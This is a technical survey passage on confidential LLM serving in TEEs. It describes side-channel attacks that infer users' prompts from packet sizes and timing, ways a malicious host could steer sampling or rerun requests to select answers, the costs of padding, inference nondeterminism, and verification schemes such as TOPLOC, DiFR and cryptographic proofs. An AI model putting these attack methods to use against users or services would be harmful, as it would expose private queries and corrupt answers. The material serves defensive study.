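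Broader questions gave weaker results. On ChatGPT's website, running GPT-4o, Carlini and Nasr separated medical questions from programming questions with 82% accuracy and identified which of ten languages was used 48% of the time. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 was no better than guessing a month later, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

An attacker who can add text to a user's prompt may learn exact details of that prompt without seeing the reply. Carlini and Nasr hid a number in a prompt and searched for a yes-or-no question about its first digit that only the large model could answer. The small model always drafted "no". When the answer was "yes", the large model rejected the draft, which delayed the second token. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the best question produced the expected timing difference 97.2% of the time.

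Network delays blur such timing, so Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used packet size instead in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. If the server sends all the tokens from one step together, a larger packet means that the large model accepted more of the draft. The researchers sent 50 medical questions to a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away and tried to identify each question from the traffic.

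| Signal | Correct at temperature 0.3 | Correct at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Packet size | 77.6% | 24.0% |
| Packet timing | 14.4% | 4.8% |
| Guessing | 2% | 2% |

The attacker in this test had a list of all 50 questions. In tests on three other speculative decoding systems, where the attacker had trained on different wordings of the questions, the best results ranged from 18.8% to 40%. Padding each token to the same length did not stop the attack, because the packets still showed how many tokens each step had produced.

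### Why the attacks should also work against a TEE

None of these studies reports an attack on a service running in a TEE. They tested ordinary commercial services and open models on ordinary servers. There is still a strong argument that the passive attacks would work against TEE services, because they use only network packets, which travel the same path in either case. If a confidential VM and an ordinary server send the same text in the same pieces, the encrypted packets have the same lengths. However, a TEE service could pad its replies better than the tested services did.

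A malicious host can time packets more accurately than an observer further along the network because it sees each one as the confidential VM sends it, before any network delay. It may also have other clues to the model's speed, such as the timing of transfers between the CPU and the GPU.

### The price of identical replies

To remove all these signals, a service would have to make every reply the same total length and send it in equal-sized packets at equal intervals. This is hard with language models because an answer's length isn't known until the model finishes it, and the model's speed varies with the text and with other users' traffic.

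Suppose answers average 400 tokens and the longest allowed is 2,000. If the service pads every reply to 2,000 tokens, it sends

2,000 / 400 = 5

times as much data. The padding requires no work from the model, and at about 100 bytes per token an average reply grows only from 40 to 200 kilobytes. The time is harder to accept. At 50 tokens per second, the average answer is complete after 8 seconds, but the transmission lasts 40. The user can read the answer as it arrives, but if they send a follow-up question before the padding ends, an observer learns that the answer was short.

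A compromise that needs less padding is to round each reply up to 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. Any answer longer than 125 tokens is then padded to less than twice its length, and the total length reveals only which of the four sizes was used, which is at most two bits of information.

Sending packets at a steady rate involves a similar choice. If the rate is too slow, finished tokens wait, and if it is too fast, many packets are empty. Carlini and Nasr estimated that one packet every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase the data sent by 50% to 300%. One packet every 80 milliseconds would increase it by less than 10% but delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. A steady rate hides the model's speed, but the stream still ends when the answer does unless the service also pads the total length.

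Making packets equal in size also adds a lot of traffic under speculative decoding, because each packet needs room for the step that produces the most tokens. Wei and colleagues padded the text in each packet to 1,024 bytes, which made their attack no better than guessing but multiplied the amount of text by 230, not counting formatting. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's chatbot adds 102 bytes of formatting to each token. With that included, the traffic would grow about elevenfold.

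A TEE service must pad responses inside the confidential VM, before encrypting them. Attestation can then cover the padding code too. A proxy outside the VM could hide message lengths from the internet provider but not from the host.

### What providers have adopted

Most providers have chosen cheaper defences that leave part of the signal in place.

| Defence | Used by | What still leaks | Delay |
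|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft Azure, Mistral | Timing, number of packets, broad patterns in size | Almost none |
| Grouping tokens | Google, Anthropic, Alibaba | Size and timing of each group | Grows with the size of the group |
| Constant-rate sending | No provider named in these studies | Total length, unless padded | 4–13 ms per token in the 80 ms example |
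| No streaming | Users of services that offer the option | Total length and total time | The user waits for the whole answer |

OpenAI added a field of random length to its streamed replies in August 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or reported their attack. Mistral followed in September and Azure in October. xAI also deployed a fix in August. Other providers declined to act or did not reply. Grouping tokens is an older practice, which McDonald and Bar Or think providers introduced for efficiency rather than privacy.

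McDonald and Bar Or tested the lower-overhead defences on GPT-4o mini. Random padding lowered the attack's AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%, and grouping five tokens lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Grouping worked much better on most of the other models they tried. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. This is plausible even though the AUPRC stayed high, because an attack on an unprotected model that scored 93.4% in the main test had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall. But Microsoft is assessing its own fix, and in a longer test the attack kept improving as the researchers collected more data.

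Wei and colleagues found that stronger random padding, of up to 48 bytes per packet, reduced their attack's accuracy to near chance on two speculative decoding systems. On a third, which drafts text by looking it up in a store of past conversations, the attack still identified 27% to 34% of the questions. The padding increased the amount of text five to eight times.

Turning off streaming removes the token-by-token signal, but in the example above, the user would wait 8 seconds on average before seeing the first word. An observer would still learn roughly how long the answer was and how long it took to write. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes how an attacker can estimate the number of tokens from the total time and compare it with the number of bytes. The ratio of bytes to tokens differs between languages, so it can reveal which one the user is writing in.

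Any of these defences can fail if the text passes through another program on its way to the user. Zhang and colleagues identified the topic of medical questions 73.0% of the time by watching traffic from OpenAI's GPT-4o API, which grouped tokens. Their accuracy rose to 92.0% when they put a chatbot built with a popular web framework in front of a GPT model, because the chatbot passed the answer to the browser one token at a time. The clinic could leak topics in the same way if its application received padded answers from the TEE and streamed them to doctors' browsers token by token.

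## What does integrity mean when the same prompt can produce different answers?

Padding and separate caches help keep the clinic's notes private, but the clinic also needs to know that nobody has tampered with the answer. A user can check an ordinary program's output by running the program again and comparing the results, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently even when nobody has interfered.

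### Why a second run can check an ordinary program

Suppose a payroll program runs in a TEE. Attestation identifies its code, the hardware stops the host from altering its memory, and the user knows the input. If the program is deterministic, these facts fix the output:

y = f(x),

where f is the attested program and x is its complete input. Anyone can run the same program on the same input elsewhere, and a different result proves that at least one of the runs went wrong.

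The argument holds only if all of its premises do, and memory protection depends on up-to-date firmware. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for April 2026 describe an AMD flaw that could have let a malicious hypervisor write into the memory of an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The August bulletins describe several flaws in Intel's TDX firmware that could have let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google has fixed the AMD and Intel flaws on its own servers. Such flaws threaten other software, such as a payroll program, as much as they threaten a model server.

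A model server has a further problem, which is that the user doesn't know its complete input. A more accurate formula for the answer is

y = f(x, r, b, c, h),

where x is the prompt with its settings and the other letters stand for inputs that the user does not see.

| Hidden input | What determines it | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws, r | The server's random number generator | Selects a different token from the same probabilities |
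| Batch, b | Other users' requests and their timing | Changes the order of additions |
| Cache hits, c | Earlier requests | Changes how the server groups additions |
| Hardware, h | The operator's choice of GPUs | Changes how the GPUs divide the work |

To repeat a run exactly, someone would have to record all of these for every token. The batch includes other people's prompts, which a private service should not give to anyone checking an answer.

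### How a rounding error becomes a different text

The last three hidden inputs matter because computers round after each addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Standard 64-bit numbers hold about 16 significant digits, and near 10²⁰ neighbouring numbers are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ therefore changes nothing:

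(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Language models often use a much coarser format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 and then adds 0.0027, the result rounds back to 1 each time. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

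Such an error changes the text only if it changes which token the server picks. At temperature zero there is no random draw, and the server simply takes the token with the highest score. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". On a differently configured system, the same prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the model wrote "have". The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap in the first run was

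ln(49.75 / 43.91) ≈ 0.125,

and in the second it had all but vanished. For scores between 16 and 32, 0.125 is the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, so a single rounding step can be enough.

### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, ending in "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so fact-checking would not flag either.

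The result of a GPU calculation can depend on how many inputs are processed together. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row by a matrix, the result differed from the result for the same row in a batch of 2,048. With a small batch, GPU software may split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy. A common explanation for different answers to the same prompt is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results as they finish, but the lab found that this is not the main cause. When it ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same bits each time.

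The lab concluded that the answers varied mainly because the batch size changed with the number of people using the service. When it replaced the affected operations with batch-invariant versions, all 1,000 answers came out identical, which is strong evidence for the diagnosis.

Cache hits can have a similar effect. Suppose a server adds up attention results in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 are new, it needs four blocks, so it adds the same numbers in different groups. This fits the earlier finding by Qin and colleagues that reusing a cached prefix usually changed the scores slightly.

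### How often answers change

Few individual tokens change. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, compared tokens from batched requests with those from a batch-invariant reference in five models. They stopped each comparison at the first difference, since later differences could simply follow from it. Batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering mathematics questions, the figure was 0.48%. If every token had this chance of changing independently, a 400-token answer would come through unchanged with probability

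0.9952⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 15%.

The calculation assumes that changes are independent, but real changes cluster where two tokens nearly tie. It still shows how rare changes can alter most long answers.

In the Llama and Qwen models, the replacement was always one of the three highest-scoring tokens, but in a DeepSeek model trained for long reasoning, about 10% of replacements came from outside the top 50. Near ties therefore explain most, but not all, of the changes.

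*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) examined 32,640 steps in a small Qwen model. Moving from single requests to batches of 32 changed 62 tokens, all at steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Rerunning the single requests changed none. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, apparently because the software added numbers in the same order for all three. The variation is therefore better described as a choice among a few ways of doing the arithmetic than as random noise.

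Tests can easily miss the effect of batching. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used sequences of 256 tokens, batching altered the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps. With 512 tokens, it never altered the gap. Someone who tested only the longer sequences would wrongly conclude that the server was deterministic.

Changing the hardware as well has a larger effect. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With bfloat16, more than 90% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems differed between configurations, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy also varied, with a standard deviation across configurations of about 9 percentage points on 30 competition problems. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because each question counts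 for more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

The studies disagree about which batch sizes cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues found more with small batches, while *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found more with large ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. An operator therefore can't count on a particular batch size to make answers repeatable. According to *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, hosted services don't guarantee determinism either, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that results can vary even at temperature zero.

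### What the TEE still guarantees

For a model server, integrity has to refer to how an answer was produced, not whether it matches a single correct output. If the TEE works, the attested code produced the answer from the attested weights, and the host did not edit it or substitute another model's text. The answer is then a random sample from roughly the model's distribution of answers to the prompt.

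"Roughly" is needed because rounding also shifts the probabilities. Fu and colleagues measured these shifts with four models on four kinds of AI processor, running each test 50 times. About 90% of the probabilities they recorded varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The largest shifts affected tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. When only two tokens are plausible, a small change Δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of the first by about

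p(1 − p)Δ.

If Δ is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, while one of 99% moves by only 0.1.

These shifts can add up over a long answer. Let δ be the average share of probability that rounding moves from some tokens to others at each step. Over n tokens, the probability of any particular kind of answer can change by at most n × δ. If δ were 0.0001, that probability could change by up to 4 percentage points over a 400-token answer. The guarantee is tighter for a one-word classification than for a long report, although errors in different directions may partly cancel.

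Suppose the clinic asks twice whether two drugs interact, and the model answers "yes" once and "no" once. An honest server can produce both answers, so the inconsistency is not evidence of tampering. For the same reason, a dishonest host could try to influence which answer the clinic receives without changing the attested code.

### Random numbers inside a confidential VM

To sample a token, the server draws a number u between 0 and 1. For example, if "no" has a probability of 99% and "yes" has 1%, the server could output "yes" whenever u is above 0.99. A host that controlled u at every step could steer the model towards any text that the sampling settings allow, however unlikely.

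An ordinary Linux system collects randomness mainly from the timing of interrupts, the signals that devices send when they need attention. In a confidential VM, the host delivers the interrupts and can observe or manipulate them. Intel and AMD processors also have instructions, RDRAND and RDSEED, that return numbers from a random number generator inside the chip. Donenfeld (2024), in *x86/coco*, calls RDRAND the only source of randomness left to a confidential VM, because a malicious host can observe or modify nearly everything else that enters it.

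In January 2024, Linux developers discussed what should happen if this source fails. Shutemov, in *Randomness on confidential computing platforms*, pointed out that heavy use from several processor cores can make both instructions fail. A host could deliberately cause this to make the VM fall back on sources the host controls. Dave Hansen of Intel replied that this was a theoretical attack and that developers had bigger problems. His colleague Elena Reshetova answered that a program asking Linux for random numbers cannot tell that they are weak, so a warning in the system log would not help.

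Since April 2024, a confidential Linux VM stops during boot if it cannot obtain 256 bits from RDRAND. Phoronix's *CoCo VMs On Linux Will Now Panic If RdRand Is Broken* reports that the change was part of Linux 6.9. A host can exploit this rule to keep a VM from starting, but it could do that anyway. After startup, the Linux generator can produce further numbers from its secret starting value, so a later RDRAND failure matters much less. Intel likewise advises developers to make TDX virtual machines use RDRAND or RDSEED.

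The rule protects against an instruction that reports failure, but not one that returns bad numbers and reports success. Three faults in AMD processors, disclosed in 2025, show how the hardware source can go wrong.

The most serious flaw let a host administrator load unauthorised microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Openwall (2025) describes a demonstration, published by Google's researchers, that made RDRAND, the processor's random-number instruction, return 4 on EPYC Milan and Genoa processors. A real attacker would presumably prefer predictable numbers that looked random. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. AMD issued a fix and says that a confidential VM can confirm through its attestation report that the fix is installed. On Milan, though, a client should not rely on the reported version, because Shen and Qin showed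 that an attacker can forge it.

GCVE's *CVE-2024-21977* (2025) describes a second fault, which could let a privileged attacker make RDRAND's output less random after a microcode update. The entry lists no known exploitation.

The third is the Zen 5 fault that Sardar and colleagues said might leak keys. According to AMD, the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED could return zero too often while reporting success, but the 64-bit form worked correctly. Google Cloud adds that 64-bit Linux uses the unaffected form, so the fault endangered only programs that called the shorter forms directly. The fault is therefore much less worrying for a model server that gets its random numbers from Linux.

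Hardware randomness doesn't help if the model server doesn't use it. The server normally draws its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which is only as unpredictable as its seed. If the operator sets a fixed seed or the server takes it from the clock, the host may be able to work out the sequence. With public weights and a known prompt, the host could try many seeds on its own computer and choose one that produced the answer it wanted. The attested code should therefore take the seed from Linux's generator or let the client contribute to the seed.

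### Settings the host can choose

A measurement covers only the configuration that the measured code includes or checks. If the model server reads its sampling temperature from an unmeasured file, the host can change the distribution of answers without altering the program. The host could do more damage by adding a hidden instruction before the user's prompt.

The measured configuration should fix every such setting, including any limit on expert capacity, because such a limit could let other users' tokens influence the answer. Users can send the settings they choose inside the encrypted request. The server should reject any request it cannot carry out as specified, because otherwise the host could force it to use different settings.

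### Getting a chosen answer by rerunning the model

Even with secure random numbers and fixed settings, a host could run the model repeatedly and deliver only the answer it likes. Suppose the clinic asks whether a treatment is justified, and the insurer that would pay for it also runs the server. If the model says "no" with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs says "no" is

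1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability in one run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If an answer has probability p = 0.01 on each independent run, the chance of getting it at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attested code produces each answer correctly, but the dishonest selection among them happens outside the TEE, so an attestation does not reveal it.

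The insurer first has to recognise a "no" without being able to read the encrypted reply. The reply's length or timing might give it away, as might a visible action such as a booking that the clinic's software makes after a "yes". Suppose that some signal appears for a share s of the "no" answers and, by mistake, for a share e of the others. If the insurer reruns the model until it sees the signal, the delivered answer is "no" with probability

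ps / (ps + (1 − p)e).

With p = 1%, s = 90% and e = 5%, this is about 15%, or 15 times the honest rate of 1%. If e were 0.5%, it would be about 65%. Padding replies makes the signal less reliable, so it helps protect integrity as well as privacy.

The insurer also has to get the same request processed again. It can do this by breaking the connection before delivering an unwanted answer and waiting for the clinic's software to retry. Replaying a recorded TLS message wouldn't work, because each connection has its own keys and the protocol rejects repeated messages. If the software retries at most three times, the insurer gets four answers, with only a 3.9% chance that at least one is "no". Generating a hundred complete answers at 8 seconds each would take more than 13 minutes, which most users would notice.

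Some services might instead let clients encrypt a request with a server's long-lived public key, without an interactive session. Unless there is further protection, the host could store such a request and submit it many times, perhaps to several servers at once, and the client would see only a short delay.

A lower temperature also makes this kind of selection harder. Suppose the answer depends on a single token, "yes" or "no". If "no" has a probability of 1% at temperature 1, it has a probability of about 0.01% at temperature 0.5, and a hundred runs would have only about a 1% chance of producing at least one "no". At temperature zero, the host can still try to influence the batch by delaying requests or sending its own, but this gives it a choice of answers mainly when the deciding tokens are nearly tied.

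These figures were calculated, not measured in an attack on a working service. The nondeterminism experiments described above measured accidental variation and did not test a host that deliberately reruns requests.

### One-time request numbers and rollback

To prevent hidden reruns, the client can put a fresh number in each encrypted request. The TEE accepts each number only once and repeats it in the reply. The TEE has to record the number before it starts generating. Otherwise, the host could observe the encrypted answer, stop the VM before the number is recorded, and rerun the request.

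If the VM really crashes, the one-time number is used up and the user has no answer. The client then has to send a new request, which gives a dishonest host another chance to get an answer it prefers. One-time numbers stop reruns that the client doesn't know about, but the client must limit and log its own retries.

The list of used numbers also has to survive a restart. If the TEE keeps it only in memory, the host can erase it by restarting the VM. If the TEE saves an encrypted copy to disk, the host can put back an older copy that lacks the latest numbers. The older copy still decrypts correctly because the TEE encrypted it. To detect this rollback, the TEE can store a counter value with the list and compare it with a counter that the host can't reset, such as one in a security chip or one shared by several independent machines.

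A simpler method is to create new decryption keys each time the VM starts and never save them. After a restart, the server can't read old requests, so it doesn't need the old list. If each server has its own keys, the host also can't send one request to several servers. Ordinary TLS sessions that end inside the TEE can provide both protections.

Live migration, which moves a running VM to another machine, complicates this because the keys and the list move with the VM. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) is Google's review of Intel's version. Whatever the design, only one copy of the VM may continue after the move, because two running copies could each accept the same request number.

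Another approach is to make reruns useless. The TEE can calculate the random seed from the request number N and a secret key K:

seed = MAC(K, N).

A second run of the same request then uses the same random draws. For this to work after a restart or on another server, the TEEs must keep K and share it securely. The host could still gain a little from rounding differences between batches, unless the server also uses batch-invariant arithmetic, which is slower.

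## Can the answers of a probabilistic model be checked afterwards?

One-time request numbers and secret seeds protect an answer only while the TEE works. An operator with a stolen Intel key can forge attestations, a faulty chip can corrupt a calculation, and a host can change any setting that the measurement leaves out. If the weights are secret, the attested hash could belong to a cheaper, compressed model. Checking the answers themselves can catch some of these problems, whatever their cause.

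Ordinary services have had problems of this kind. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the server from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Attestation would not have caught it, because the server was running the company's own code. The paper also cites an evaluation of companies that host the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version in tool use.

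### Making a second run match the first

The most direct check is to run the prompt again and compare the answers, which requires a server that gives the same answer twice. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by replacing some of the kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for each operation. Its batch-invariant kernels add a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Only normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention needed new kernels, because the other operations don't involve long sums. For matrix multiplication, the lab used the same kernel configuration for every batch size, and this was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

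Attention was harder, because a GPU has to split a long KV cache among its cores. A standard kernel sets the number of pieces and then divides the cache evenly, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another. The lab instead fixed the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always become three full pieces and one of 232.

Both vLLM and SGLang now have a mode based on this work. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that each request can carry its own sampling seed, with 42 as the default. A confidential service should not use that default, because the host would know it.

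Early tests suggested that deterministic inference was moderately slower. Thinking Machines Lab's modified vLLM took 42 seconds to write 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds normally, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%. Newer measurements show larger slowdowns. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues served a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on four H100s. Each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode as in its normal mode, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. The highest figures came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so a lightly used service would slow down less. The slowdown can also affect users who did not request repeatable answers. According to *LLM-42*, one request that needs determinism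 can force its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

Several systems avoid most of this slowdown by keeping the fast kernels. *CoRun* and *BlockLock* (2026) give the kernels batches of a fixed shape, so that a request's sums no longer depend on how many others arrive. In BlockLock's tests, this added 5.4–6.9% to the latency of two Qwen models. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels already add each request's numbers in a fixed order, and that answers change because the server picks different kernels for different batches. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine this choice (six for the Llama model). With settings tuned for the expected traffic, tokens took 4–17% longer than normal. Settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic made tokens take up to 4.17 times as long as they did with the right settings.

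Results are still repeatable only on the same type of GPU. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service that runs each request on one declared GPU model. They hashed the prompt, scores and tokens of each run together, and all 10,000 hashes matched across runs on H100s, including runs on different machines. None matched between an A100 and an H100, but the scores differed by only about 10⁻⁷, so many of the texts may still have been identical. During testing, they also traced some mismatches to faulty memory, which an attestation would not have revealed, and turned on error correction to deal with it.

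### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

A checker with different hardware has to accept small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the model's internal numbers instead of its words. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers from the output of the model's last layer, along with their positions, and encodes them as a polynomial with 128 two-byte coefficients. Two more bytes for decoding bring the total to 258 bytes. Large numbers work best because rounding barely changes them, while it can wipe out small ones.

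The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass. Like a prefill, this is much faster than generating the answer token by token. The checker then compares exponents, the parts of the stored numbers that set their rough size, and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ. It also limits how much the remaining digits can differ.

Ong and colleagues tested models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software, at most 28 exponents differed. A hidden instruction, such as one to praise tacos, changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125. The test therefore made no mistakes, but the researchers had chosen its limits after studying the errors in honest runs, so new hardware might produce some false alarms. The test could not reliably tell 8-bit arithmetic from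 16-bit unless the hardware and software matched, and the researchers expect small changes to a prompt to be hard to detect.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint proves that the right model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. The insurer in the earlier example could write "no" itself, run the advertised model over that answer and produce a perfect fingerprint. A provider could also save money by letting a small model write the answer and using the large one only for the single pass that produces the fingerprint. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, has the same weakness, but it needs 25–75% less data than TOPLOC and can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens.

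*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a use of TOPLOC in which these weaknesses matter less. The project trained a model with answers generated on strangers' computers and used separate checks for the sampling. Checking the answers was up to 100 times faster than generating them. The checkers could test randomly chosen batches and penalise failures, and no participant knew in advance which ones would be tested.

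### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, checks the sampling too. It relies on a way of sampling that vLLM already uses. For each possible token i, the server takes the model's score z(i), adds random noise g(i) multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can generate the same noise. If the provider chose token t, the checker calculates

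gap = max[z(i) + T g(i)] − [z(t) + T g(t)],

where the maximum runs over all tokens. The gap is zero if the checker would have picked the same token. If "yes" totals 5.30 and "no" 5.28, an honest provider might pick "no" because of rounding, and the gap is only 0.02. If "no" totals 2.10, the gap is 3.20, which rounding can hardly explain. The checker always continues from the provider's text, so one different token doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison.

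More than 98% of tokens matched between honest providers and checkers. To find dishonest or faulty providers, Karvonen and colleagues averaged the gaps over many tokens and compared the result with honest runs. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, generating about a million tokens in each configuration. With false alarms allowed for at most 1% of honest batches, they could distinguish 4-bit compression from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the KV cache in 8-bit numbers, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

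The mixture-of-experts model was harder to check when honest providers used different GPUs. The average gap was then no longer enough to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare large gaps made both detectable again. With matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even these small changes.

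If the clinic chooses the seed and sends it encrypted, hidden reruns also become almost useless. But the checker needs the model's weights and must know exactly how the provider samples. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested speculative decoding. At temperature zero no seed is needed, so customers can already check open models this way. However, a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

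### How many tokens a check needs

Suppose an honest provider and a checker disagree on 1% of tokens, and a tampered model raises this to 4%. If disagreements occur independently at a rate p, the number among n tokens follows a binomial distribution with mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). The checker raises an alarm if the number of disagreements exceeds some threshold.

| Tokens checked | Expected if honest | Expected if tampered | Alarm at | False alarms | Missed tampering |
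|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7.9% | 23% |
| 300 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 600 | 6 | 24 | 13 | 0.8% | 0.5% |

About 600 tokens, or one or two ordinary answers, are therefore enough to keep both kinds of error below 1%. The number of tokens needed grows quickly as the two disagreement rates get closer. If tampering raised disagreement only from 1% to 1.5%, the checker would need more than 10,000 tokens.

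In practice, disagreements cluster around near ties. If they came in groups of three, the checker would need roughly three times as many tokens. A service should therefore set its threshold from honest runs on similar text rather than from this formula.

### Testing only the distribution of answers

Many companies will not reveal their seeds or weights. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) shows how a customer can still compare a service with a trusted source of the same model. The customer sends the same prompts to both and measures how closely pairs of answers agree, character by character or token by token. If answers from different sources agree less than answers from the same source, and chance would not explain the gap, the customer concludes that the models differ.

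*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's answers, sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, differed from the official models' answers on two sets of test questions. The study used a 5% significance level, so about one honest comparison in 20 would fail by chance. According to the paper, passing does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts tried.

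Distribution tests are weaker than a comparison under a shared seed. Karvonen and colleagues cite a related test that needs 100 reference answers per prompt and still can't reliably detect 8-bit compression. They also defeated a simple test based on the average improbability of the tokens by adjusting a compressed model's temperature. They argue that other distribution tests can be manipulated too, but they attacked only this one. Even so, a distribution test can reveal a change in how often an answer appears, which a rerun without a seed can't. If the insurer's selection raised the share of "no" answers from 1% to 15%, the clinic would probably notice after asking the same question 60 times, because it would get about nine "no" answers instead of the expected 0.6.

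### Proofs that replace the second run

A cryptographic proof lets a checker confirm a calculation without repeating it. A test for matrix multiplication illustrates the idea. Suppose a server claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The checker picks a random vector r and tests whether

Cr = A(Br).

This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product directly takes n³. For n = 4,096, that is 50 million instead of 69 billion. If C is wrong, a random r will almost always reveal the error. Proof systems extend such random checks to every step of a model, and the checker needs only a cryptographic commitment to the weights, similar to a hash.

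The server has to do far more work than the checker. Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate appears to be much too high, because it counts 986 seconds for every token. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time for the same model at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, which comes to

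30.2 × 10⁻¹² × 13 × 10⁹ × 2,000 ≈ 785 seconds,

or 13 minutes. *Sable*'s own system takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second with Qwen2.5-32B, so proving 4,096 tokens takes between one and two minutes. Part of the improvement comes from a newer GPU. Its proofs also lack zero knowledge, the property that a proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true, so they might leak information about secret weights.

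According to *Sable*, the rival system FlashProve has proved outputs from a much larger mixture-of-experts model. FlashProve takes about 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token, and its proofs are zero-knowledge. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs of complete replies that an Apple M1 processor can verify. Proving is much slower on servers without a GPU. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a 24-thread test proved only 57 tokens per minute for a model with 270 million parameters.

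At these figures, proofs are practical for an occasional important answer but would take a lot of computation for every reply in a chat. Proofs also require the server to follow fixed arithmetic. *Sable*, for example, specifies every rounding step, so a server could not choose kernels purely for speed.

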